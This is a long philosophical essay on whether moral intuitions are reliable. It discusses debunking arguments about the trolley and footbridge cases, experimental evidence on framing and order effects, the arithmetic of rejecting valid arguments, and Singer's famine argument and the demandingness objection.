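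Abstract intuitions also have a characteristic fault. People judge a general claim by the typical cases that come to mind. For example, the claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first seems true until one considers Huemer's case of two assassins who fire at the same informer. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty had not fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him a moment later, so the claim is false. The principle about rights has a similar problem. Michael Tooley, who defended it in 1972, had to qualify it because people who are temporarily unconscious don't lose their right to life.

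Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which restrict moral theories without judging anything good or bad. For example, if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Another is that if two things are exactly alike in every non-moral respect, they are alike morally. It is hard to see how self-interest or culture could have produced these intuitions. People also tend to call a proposed counterexample to one of them a paradox, whereas they simply accept the example of the two assassins.

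Formal intuitions can conflict with common moral beliefs. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways even to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose one act would lower Paul's well-being by one unit and raise Rita's by two, and another would lower Rita's by one and raise Paul's by two. If both acts harm someone in the forbidden way, each is wrong. Huemer's formal principle is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. Doing both would then be wrong, which seems absurd because it would leave Paul and Rita each one unit better off.

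However, the principle can fail. Two drugs might each be poisonous alone but cure a patient when given together, so it would be wrong to give only one but right to give both. Huemer also states a version that avoids this problem: if it is wrong to do the first act, and wrong to do the second given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. A defender of the common belief can accept this version and say that the second act stops being wrong once one has done the first. Huemer leaves the matter open. He thinks the most reasonable case for utilitarianism starts from formal intuitions, and says he feels drawn to it on some days, until he remembers the doctor who kills a patient to harvest his organs.

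### Debunking the footbridge

A debunking argument gives a reason to trust a belief or intuition less, namely that its cause has no connection with its truth. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have made the best-known one, which concerns two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that diverts it towards one person. Most people think you should throw the switch. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think you shouldn't. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify both judgments.

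In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that makes it wrong to push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people, but right to throw a switch that diverts the trolley from five people to one. Greene's brain scans had suggested that pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction but throwing a switch does not. Singer attributes this difference to evolution. For most of human history, people could only harm each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved strong, immediate feelings about such acts. Railway switches are too recent for people to have evolved similar feelings about them. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only recently. He thinks it would be right to push the stranger, because one death is a lesser tragedy than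 five.

The judgment that one death is better than five may also be an intuition. Singer suggests that it is a rational one, since natural selection would not have favoured concern for strangers as such. He also distrusts reflective equilibrium, because he sees little point in building a theory to fit judgments that people inherited from small groups of early humans. Defenders of the method answer that it can take account of where judgments come from. Singer replies that if the method lets people discard any judgment, it has almost no content.

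Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, distinguishes several arguments that Singer and Greene may seem to be making. Some are plainly weak. An intuition isn't unreliable just because it involves emotion, as many philosophers think that emotions help people notice what matters. An evolutionary origin doesn't make it unreliable either, since the ability to do mathematics and the tendency to count lives presumably evolved too. The best version of the argument is that people object to pushing the stranger because the harm is close and personal, that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that their intuition therefore deserves no weight.

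Berker's main objection is that no brain scan could show that closeness is morally irrelevant. The claim that it is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and once a person accepts it, the argument works equally well without the neuroscience. Opponents of utilitarianism can likewise argue that the intuition in favour of pushing is unreliable because it leaves out the fact that the stranger and the five are separate people.

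Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. He cites a case by Frances Kamm in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, even though the harm is close and personal. If the real difference between the switch and footbridge cases is something other than closeness, that factor may be morally relevant.

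This is a strong reply to the claim that neuroscience favours utilitarianism, but psychology could still help show which intuitions to distrust. Almost everyone agrees that it makes no moral difference in itself whether a killer touches his victim. If research showed that people's judgments about the footbridge depended only on touch, they would have good reason to distrust those judgments. Berker accepts that brain scans could give clues about what people are responding to, but he thinks only moral reflection can settle whether it is morally relevant.

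### How far debunking spreads

Guy Kahane argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that nobody in a moral debate can use evolution to debunk only the intuitions they dislike without inviting the broader argument that evolution has made all moral beliefs unreliable. Selective debunking, he argues, presupposes that there are objective moral truths. If moral truth depended on human attitudes, the fact that evolution had shaped those attitudes would be no objection to them. But someone who thinks there are objective moral truths then faces the broader argument.

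Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution discredits people's preference for themselves and their families, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally. In *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), Kahane replies that if this argument works, they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad. Evolution easily explains that conviction, since animals that didn't mind injury were less likely to survive. Without that conviction, the principle that everyone's good matters equally gives no reason to relieve anyone's pain.

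The same problem arises over eating meat. A vegetarian might say that people think human beings matter more than animals only because natural selection favoured loyalty to one's own kind. The meat eater can answer that natural selection also explains why pain seems bad, which is the vegetarian's own starting point. The vegetarian might reply that anyone with a toothache knows directly that pain is bad. That seems right about the toothache, but concluding that a pig's pain matters too requires a further intuition.

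### Comparing similar cases

Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that debunking arguments fail when they target too many moral beliefs at once. Discrediting a large group of moral beliefs requires finding an influence that is both a main cause of them all and a source of error, and they argue that the known influences rarely meet both conditions. Evolution has influenced most moral beliefs, but it did so partly by making people care about fairness and the suffering of others, and those concerns are hardly a source of error on any plausible account of morality. The wording of a moral question is clearly irrelevant to its answer, but in most experiments rewording the question changes few people's minds.

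Kumar and May recommend comparing two similar cases instead. If someone judges the cases differently mainly because of a morally irrelevant feature, at least one of the judgments is unjustified. Their example is Frank, who thinks dog fighting is wrong but eats meat from factory farms. Suppose he discovers that he judges the two practices differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals aren't. Familiarity is irrelevant here, so he should think both are wrong or neither is. If he is more confident that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is permissible, he should change his mind about factory farming.

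Kumar and May accept that their method needs a moral premise about relevance, as Berker says all such arguments do. The premise only has to be more plausible than the judgments they use it to challenge, and "familiarity doesn't matter" is much more plausible than most claims about farming. Their argument also avoids Kahane's objection, because it doesn't depend on evolution or on a general suspicion of moral beliefs.

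The method can go wrong if someone describes the difference badly. Kumar and May consider a person who supports affirmative action for Black applicants but not for white ones. If skin colour were the only difference, the person would be inconsistent, but the real difference may be a history of mistreatment, which does seem relevant. Frank might similarly say that he objects to dog fighting because the spectators enjoy the violence, whereas farmers treat suffering as an unwanted cost. That could well justify a lower opinion of the spectators, but it is harder to see why it would matter to the animals.

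### The wisdom of repugnance

The American bioethicist Leon Kass trusts intuitions that Huemer's rules would mostly exclude. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which people can't fully articulate through reason. His examples were father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He asked whether people's revulsion at these is suspect just because they can't fully justify it. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this was not always for the better.

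Kass's view has some merit. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately said it was wrong, and many still said so after running out of reasons. Singer treats their reaction as a sign of how little reasoning lies behind moral judgment. But Kumar and May cite Peter Railton's suggestion that people may be responding to the harm that incest usually does, which Julie and Mark escaped by luck. If so, the intuition reflects knowledge that people can't easily express, which is roughly what Kass claims for repugnance.

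But people have felt the same repugnance at things that almost nobody now condemns. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. Sex between men provoked the same revulsion in Bentham's day. Many people recoiled from in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and Kass himself had argued against it in the early 1970s. People also fail to feel repugnance when they should. Slaveholders lived for generations among the people they owned, and most seem to have felt quite comfortable.

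Kumar and May discuss Daniel Kelly's view that disgust produces so many false alarms because it evolved to protect people from disease, and missing an infection is much worse than avoiding a harmless meal. Kelly concludes that disgust is irrelevant to whether a moral belief is justified. Kumar and May think this goes too far, because disgust can change with experience, and cheating and hypocrisy also disgust people.

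Disgust can also occur without any moral intuition. Killoren notes that the sight of open-heart surgery disgusts many people, though it doesn't seem to them that the surgeon is doing anything wrong. Similarly, a viewer who feels sick at the blood in a slaughterhouse film has learned little about whether slaughter is wrong. If it also seems to her that someone is wronging the animal, she has an intuition that she can test in the ways suggested by Huemer and by Kumar and May.

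*Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* argues that people who claim to know a moral truth that many others have denied must explain what led the others astray and why they themselves avoided the error. For example, Suzy thinks that a stick in an aquarium is bent and trusts her belief because her eyesight is normal. If 10,000 people with normal eyesight think the stick is straight, her eyesight no longer explains why she would be right and they would be wrong. Similarly, Kass can't support his view of cloning by citing repugnance alone, because opponents of interracial marriage felt repugnance too. He would need to explain why repugnance is a reliable guide to cloning when it misled people about interracial marriage.

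In the same essay, Kass also argued that cloning would be an unethical experiment on the child, would confuse the child's identity and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. The first objection concerns possible harm to the child, and researchers can investigate how often cloned animals are born with defects. Huemer keeps part of traditional sexual morality on similar grounds. He thinks most prohibitions on what consenting adults do together are probably prejudice, but he exempts rules that apply benevolence and respect for others to sex. A rule against sex with children is clearly one of these, so a person can defend it without appealing to disgust.

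## What do experiments show about the stability of moral intuitions?

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other was a gamble, with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The safe programme was chosen by 72% of the people who read this description. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the safe programme, and that the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme.

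If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Unless the two programmes are equally good, the majority in one of the groups chose the worse one. This is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by a different description of the same morally relevant facts.

A person can therefore have reason to doubt an intuition without knowing how evolution or upbringing produced it. If a practice seems wrong to her under one description and fine under an equivalent one, her judgment depends partly on the wording, and the intuition is weaker evidence than it seemed. How much weaker depends on how common and how large such effects are.

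### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Some philosophers have replied that experiments on the public provide little evidence about experts. Most people have poor intuitions about infinity, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this reply with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

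Each respondent rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other was either Push, a version of the footbridge case with a hiker as the victim, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Respondents then made choices in two cases modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

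Half the respondents also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading a case before they could answer, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the other half did.

| Judgment | Respondents | Under one presentation | Under the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble | Philosophers | 79% (deaths) | 32% (lives saved) |
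| Chose the gamble | Other academics | 83% (deaths) | 43% (lives saved) |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | Everyone | 45% (Push first) | 24% (Switch first) |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | Everyone | 70% (Drop first) | 46% (Switch first) |
| Rated their two trolley cases the same | Ethics specialists | 56% (Switch second) | 26% (Switch first) |
| Rated their two trolley cases the same | Other philosophers | 52% (Switch second) | 42% (Switch first) |

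Wording affected philosophers about as much as other academics. Order mostly affected ratings of Switch. People who read Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral, while people who read it second gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. Ratings of Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People seem to judge pushing fairly firmly and, if they have just done so, to rate diverting the boxcar closer to how they rated pushing.

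Making respondents pause before answering did not reduce the influence of order and wording. The pause did affect their answers, since 39% of those who had to pause rated the two trolley cases the same, against 54% of the others. Philosophers who said they knew these problems, were experts on them or already had a stable opinion about them were no less influenced by order and wording. The ethics specialists look more influenced than their colleagues in the table, but that difference could easily be chance.

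In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of examples affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine implies that killing one person as a means to saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers who read Switch-type cases first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who read them second. If the order of two examples can change which principles a philosopher accepts, it can also change which unpopular conclusions she draws from them. But the effect didn't reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, respectively.

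Some of these shifts may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the two descriptions aren't equivalent, and it makes sense to play safe under the first and gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second case in the same way as answers to the first. Instead, answers to the second case moved towards those people gave under the opposite wording. People can also learn from the earlier case. Someone who has just thought about pushing the hiker may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who was in no danger. But learning is a poor explanation of the shifts among philosophers who have taught both cases for years.

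### How large framing effects are

The disease problem is a single, famous experiment, so it may be unusual. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral choice, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. The average effect was *d* = 0.50.

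The number *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If half of all people accept an action under one description, a *d* of 0.50 means that roughly 69% would accept it under the other. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the best-known framing effect, has a *d* of about 1.35, which is much larger than the typical effect. Experiments that reused their disease problem averaged only 0.55.

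The true average is probably below 0.50, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish a small experiment that finds little. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of this. Small experiments with weak results were scarce, and a suspicious number of results only just reached statistical significance. When they added estimates of the missing results, *d* fell to 0.22. An effect of that size would mean that changing the description raises acceptance from 50% to about 59%. This kind of correction is rough, but it reduced the effect without eliminating it.

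Framing effects also appeared in scenarios where nobody's life was at risk. The average *d* in these scenarios was 0.43, compared with 0.51 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Students were about as susceptible as other people.

### How many verdicts change

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) uses earlier experiments to estimate how likely it is that a different framing would have changed a participant's moral judgment, which an average effect doesn't show. Across those experiments, the average chance that a judgment would have stayed the same was about 80%. In one of them, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man called Nick lies about a defect in the car he is selling to Kathy. When participants read first about Kathy as a stranger and later about her as a friend, 88% judged the lie to a friend worse. When the order was reversed,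 66% did. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference as the chance that the order determined a given participant's judgment, which leaves a 78% chance that it did not.

Demaree-Cotton was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify a belief without supporting argument. He had said that a belief isn't justified if it is reasonable to think it has a 45% chance of being wrong. She replies that a one-in-five chance of having been swayed by framing is much lower, and probably low enough for a belief that one is still prepared to revise.

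McDonald and co-authors, including Sinnott-Armstrong, criticise Demaree-Cotton's estimate. They object that she left out many published experiments, and that a difference between two groups doesn't give the chance that any one person's judgment depends on the frame, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. In the car example, up to 34 people in every 100 might have dropped the judgment when the order changed while 12 others adopted it. That would also produce a difference of 22 points, but 46 people would have changed their answers. So the share whose judgment would have stayed the same is between 54% and 78%, and Demaree-Cotton's figure is the most favourable possible.

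Demaree-Cotton's 20% average also covers only one influence at a time. If five independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining someone's judgment, the chance that none did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She raises this problem and says that nobody had done the experiments needed to assess it. She also points out that the average could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. She suspects the truth is in between.

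To find out whose moral judgments change, researchers have to question the same people under both descriptions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, but not all.

Even a figure as favourable as Demaree-Cotton's should affect how much an intuition changes a person's credence. The undecided woman's credence that a practice is wrong rose from 50% to 80% because the practice seemed wrong to her. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that the description she read would make it seem wrong whether or not it is. The chance of her having this intuition then rises from 80% to 84% if the practice is wrong (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) and from 20% to 36% if it is permissible (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), so her credence should rise only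 to 70%. If the description instead favoured the practice and it still seemed wrong to her, her credence should rise to 80%, as before.

### The same question a week later

People also change their answers when the description stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, most of them British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. About a week later, they presented the same dilemmas in the same order, changing only the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

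In each of three of these dilemmas, about half the participants gave a different rating the second time. Most changes were small, but some people switched between thinking that the agent should act and thinking that the agent should not. This happened with 10% of participants for the footbridge case, 16% for a case involving a shark and 20% for one involving gas. So when someone responds differently to two descriptions of the same dilemma on different days, the change in description isn't always the cause.

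Changing a moral judgment can be a good sign if it results from further thought, but Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that further thought couldn't easily explain the changes he observed. He also found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as judgments about the more general moral statements in two standard questionnaires. People's answers therefore waver on general moral statements as well as on contrived stories about trolleys.

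### Whether the experiments tested expertise

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the early experiments on philosophers, including the one from 2012, gave them a different task from the one other people faced. Most people have to work out what they think about a trolley case, but a philosopher who has taught it for years can repeat her usual answer, and the order of the questions shouldn't affect her memory of it. Yet order did affect some philosophers, and Rini looks for explanations that wouldn't discredit expertise. Perhaps some of them weren't experts, or skimmed the questions, or had never formed an opinion and picked an answer because the survey required one.

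Rini also suggests that some philosophers know their opinions on these cases waver. If so, they would be unlikely to build a theory on them. For reflective equilibrium, Rawls wanted people to use only considered judgments, which they hold with confidence and without hesitation. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of the cases had less influence on non-philosophers' confident judgments. This suggests people can tell to some extent which of their intuitions are unstable.

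Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 experiment partly to meet such objections, so they imposed a pause and asked participants whether they were familiar with the issues and had stable opinions about them. The philosophers who claimed a stable opinion were no steadier than the rest. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against Rini's more comforting explanations, since philosophers may be reluctant to describe their opinions as unstable. Rini recommends asking the same philosophers the same questions at different times, recording how confident they are and allowing them to answer "not sure".

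Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the swimmers being saved. For others, the claim ended with the fisherman being killed instead. The wording clearly influenced laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers.

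Philosophers did worse with a version of the disease problem, although it was the scenario they were most likely to know. Framing influenced both groups across all five scenarios. Its effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even their advantage in the shark case is uncertain, because it would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may resist some distortions better than other people, but that experiments are needed to find out which ones. A philosopher's intuition about animals may therefore deserve more weight than a layperson's, but probably not much more.

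### Disgust and priming

Experimenters once reported much stranger influences on moral judgment. People supposedly condemned wrongdoing more harshly when they sat at a dirty desk or smelled something foul, and one experiment found that the scent of a cleaning product affected even philosophers' judgments. If these results were right, almost anything in a room could alter people's moral views without their noticing.

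Later research has undermined most of this evidence. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the experiments on disgust and found an average effect of only *d* = 0.11, which disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results. Knobe's *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025) describes a series of failures to replicate experiments on social priming. These experiments test whether an incidental feature of the surroundings, such as a hot drink or a picture of money, changes how people think. Horvath and Wiegmann found no good evidence for an earlier claim that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it.

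The experiments with weak results for disgust tested disgust at smells and dirt unrelated to the act being judged. They don't settle whether disgust at an act itself, such as incest or cloning, is a sign that something is wrong with it.

Framing effects have held up well, and Knobe thinks they need a new explanation now that the view that people's surroundings easily sway their minds has been discredited. He suggests that people may have perfectly stable intuitions that contradict each other. When he considers the disease problem, the safe programme seems right to him under one description and the gamble seems right under the other, but it also seems to him that the right answer can't depend on the description. He has all three intuitions at once, and they persist even though he knows they can't all be true, much as an optical illusion persists after one has measured the lines.

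If Knobe is right, someone who notices a framing effect in herself is in the same position as anyone else with conflicting intuitions. She has to work out which one to give up, but she needn't conclude that her moral sense is unstable. His account fits wording effects better than it fits the people who reversed their verdicts after a week, since they read nearly the same words both times.

### What happens when people look again

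Most framing experiments record a person's initial answer, but someone deciding what to think about eating meat can take as long as she likes. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports two studies followed by a larger experiment, in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then had a chance to judge them again. At first, participants rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs, though the average gap over all pairs was only about one point on a six-point scale.

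When participants answered again, they completely resolved 46% of their earlier inconsistencies, left 30% unchanged and made 7% larger. Those who saw both cases in a pair on one screen resolved 52%, compared with 38% for those who again saw the cases separately. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent had no clear further benefit. Some participants recognised that they had been inconsistent and still didn't change their answers.

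Schwitzgebel and Cushman, by contrast, found that thinking longer made no difference. The most likely reason for the difference in results is that a person who reflects on one description of a case may never think of the other, however long she takes. Comparing the two directly makes the conflict hard to miss. This supports Kumar and May's advice to compare similar cases, such as dog fighting and factory farming.

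Removing an inconsistency doesn't guarantee an improvement. Someone who thinks dog fighting is wrong and pig farming is fine could become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is fine too. The experiment shows that people often make their judgments consistent, but it doesn't show that they revise the mistaken one.

### Firm convictions and true ones

Most of these experiments use dilemmas that philosophers invented because they are hard to answer, and in which someone dies whatever the agent does. People can be expected to waver over whether to divert a boxcar, but it would be rash to infer that they would also waver over whether torturing a child is wrong. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau says that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture, humiliate and rape a child. Demaree-Cotton thinks he is probably right. Outside ethics, researchers have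 found that framing effects shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes, as many do about abortion. Demaree-Cotton adds that experimenters still need to confirm this for everyday moral questions.

An argument for an unpopular conclusion is weak if it depends on a slight inclination about a complicated imaginary case, because a different wording or another day might reverse the inclination. The argument from pain is less vulnerable to this, since rewording the question would change few people's minds about whether it is wrong to beat a dog for fun. The step from dogs to pigs and chickens may be less secure, and intuitions about whether a painless death wrongs an animal are probably less secure still.

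However, firmness can't settle the argument about meat, because the opposing intuition may be equally firm. A meat eater may have eaten thousands of family dinners that all seemed innocent to her. McDonald and colleagues point out that psychologists can show that a way of forming moral judgments is unreliable, by finding that it responds to things everyone agrees are irrelevant, but they can't show that it is reliable. An intuition that never changes may be responding to the truth or to a constant upbringing. For example, a planter who had found slavery natural for forty years, however anyone described it to him, would have passed all of these tests.

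## When does a counterintuitive conclusion refute the argument for it?

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The meat eater can't find a false premise in the argument from pain, but she can't believe its conclusion either. If the argument is valid, she can reason in two directions. She can start from the premises and accept that eating meat is wrong, or start from her conviction that the family dinners were innocent and infer that some premise is false, even if she can't say which. Philosophers call the first inference modus ponens and the second modus tollens.

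People have rejected arguments because the conclusions seemed obviously wrong, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. A colonist in 1688 could have argued that slavery is obviously permissible, so the Germantown Quakers must have misapplied the golden rule when they condemned it. An American in 1927 who couldn't fault the eugenicists' science could have argued that it is obviously wrong to operate on a healthy woman against her will, so their case must contain a mistake. Both arguments have the same form, so something else must explain why only the second was right.

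### The arithmetic

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of the three premises of a valid argument. Each premise then has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%. This means there is at least a 70% chance that all three are true, so her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.7.

If she gives the conclusion only 0.05, she has to revise at least one of her credences, but probability theory doesn't determine which. She could raise her credence in the conclusion to 0.7. She could also keep it at 0.05 and lower one premise from 0.9 to 0.25, or lower all three to about 0.68. Lowering them to 0.68 is enough only if no two of them could be false together. If they are independent, she would have to lower each to about 0.37. The minimum credence she must give the conclusion falls as premises are added, and ten premises with a credence of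 0.9 each set no minimum above zero.

Which revision is reasonable depends on the strength of her evidence against the conclusion. Suppose the three premises are independent, and if any of them is false, the conclusion is as likely to be true as not. She then considers the conclusion by itself, and it seems false to her. The table shows what she should believe afterwards.

| How much likelier the conclusion was to seem false if it is false than if it is true | Credence in the conclusion | Credence in each premise |
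|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 86% | 90% |
| 3 times | 68% | 84% |
| 19 times | 25% | 71% |
| 100 times | 6% | 65% |

An intuition as strong as the one in the third row would lower her credence in an open question from 50% to 5%. Here it lowers her credence only to 25%, because the premises still support the conclusion. She should be 79% confident that at least one premise is false, but still think each premise is probably true. So she can reasonably reject an argument without knowing which premise is false. But if her intuition is only as strong as the one in the second row, she should still think the conclusion is probably true.

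### Singer's argument about famine

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote as people in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. The *Study Guide* to the essay divides his argument into four premises, which are roughly these:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
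2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving money.
3. They can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
4. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.

It follows that they ought to give. Singer supports the fourth premise with the case of the drowning child.

The conclusion requires people to give much more than it first seems to. Suppose that £4,000 saves one life. After a teacher gives £4,000, other people are still dying, so the same four premises apply to her next £4,000. They keep applying until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to a life. Long before then, she will have given up her holidays, her savings and probably her house.

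Some people accept the argument and act on it. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Many others raise the demandingness objection: morality can't possibly require this much of an ordinary person, so one of the premises must be false.

People usually doubt the fourth premise, because it is far more general than the case that supports it. The drowning child case also fits a weaker principle, such as that people must carry out easy rescues in rare emergencies. One can compare the two principles by imagining a man who finds a different child drowning in the same pond every morning. Singer's principle requires him to rescue the child every time, unless he would lose something comparably important. Many people are sure that he must do so on the first morning and much less sure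 about the five-hundredth, though few would say that by then he may walk past whenever he likes.

Singer also offers a moderate principle, which notes from Pomona College compare with his strong one. It requires people to prevent something very bad only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under this principle, the teacher could perhaps keep her house and what she has promised her children, but she could hardly go on buying clothes she doesn't need. Singer prefers the strong principle but thinks even the moderate one would transform life in rich countries.

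The demandingness objection is therefore a better reason to limit Singer's conclusion than to reject it. We can believe that the teacher should give a tenth of her income even if we can't believe that she must give up nearly everything. Someone who rejects the strong principle as too demanding still needs a principle that requires saving the drowning child, and most such principles will require people to give more than most do.

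### Whether self-interest discredits the objection

Singer's defenders can reply that most people who find his conclusion incredible would have to pay if it were true. Huemer advises distrusting intuitions that favour oneself, and this one could save a person the price of a house. If self-interest would make the conclusion seem false even if it were true, the intuition belongs nearer the second row of the table than the third.

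*On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* (Beckstead 2013) makes a similar reply about a different conclusion, that people should care much more about distant generations. An objector might say that past moral errors were mostly self-serving prejudices, and that neglecting future people is not self-serving. Beckstead answers that this neglect also serves those now alive, who have power over people unable to defend their interests. Taxpayers in rich countries are in much the same position toward refugees. Beckstead also notes that typical Americans thought foreign aid took about 20% of the federal budget and wanted it cut to about 10%, when it took less than 1%. Someone who overestimates aid twentyfold may feel that her country has already done its share.

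Other influences make famine seem less pressing than the pond. In an experiment Beckstead cites, people were more willing to help one child identified by name and picture than eight children who were not. In another, people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The child in the pond is a single visible victim, and saving her solves the whole problem, whereas a gift to famine relief saves a few unknown people among millions.

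Self-interest can't fully explain why demanding moral conclusions seem wrong. A reader today loses nothing by accepting that an English clerk in 1847 ought to have given all but his bare necessities to victims of the Irish famine. If that still seems too much to ask, her reaction is some evidence for the objection, and it isn't simply a wish to protect her own money. Self-interest may still influence her, since she can probably see what the claim would imply for her.

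The philosopher David Sobel raised a different problem for the objection in 2007. If the teacher keeps her money, she avoids a cost, but a refugee bears a larger one. A morality that lets her keep it is therefore very demanding for the refugee. To call Singer's morality the more demanding one, a critic has to assume that the costs morality imposes on people matter more than the costs it allows them to suffer. That may be true, but it is much of what Singer denies. If Sobel is right, the demandingness objection depends on a disputed moral distinction, so it can't be an independent reason to accept that distinction.

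### Judgments more certain than any argument

G. E. Moore, a twentieth-century British philosopher, defended a general form of backward reasoning. A sceptic argues that you can't tell whether you are a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by scientists, so you don't know you have hands. Moore replied that he was more certain of having hands than of any premise in such an argument.

McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, explains why rejecting an argument because its conclusion is counterintuitive need not be dogmatic. Suppose three friends work out separately that each person at the table owes $18.62, and a fourth gets $16.27. Without checking the sum, you can reasonably conclude that the fourth has made a mistake. But McPherson adds that the evidence on one side has to be much stronger. If one friend remembers that a kitchen was yellow and another, slightly less observant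 friend remembers that it was beige, you should suspend judgment.

People have used Moore's reply in ethics too. *The Trouble About Moral Facts* (Scarfone 2018) quotes a 1949 dialogue by P. F. Strawson in which one speaker suggests telling anyone who denies objective morality that he knows very well Brown did wrong in beating his wife. Scarfone thinks such replies fail, and that nobody knows any moral truths even if there are some. McPherson considers a meat eater who applies the method to vegetarianism by saying that drinking a glass of milk is obviously fine, and that this is more certain than the combined premises of any argument against using animals for food.

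That reply may be too easy, because it would work against every argument for veganism, even ones nobody has thought of yet. McPherson imagines a society whose members regard radical racial and sexual inequality as common sense. Someone carefully explains the best arguments against it to them. McPherson strongly suspects that they couldn't reasonably keep their old beliefs after understanding those arguments. If common sense always overrode philosophical argument, moral philosophers could do little except justify what people already believed.

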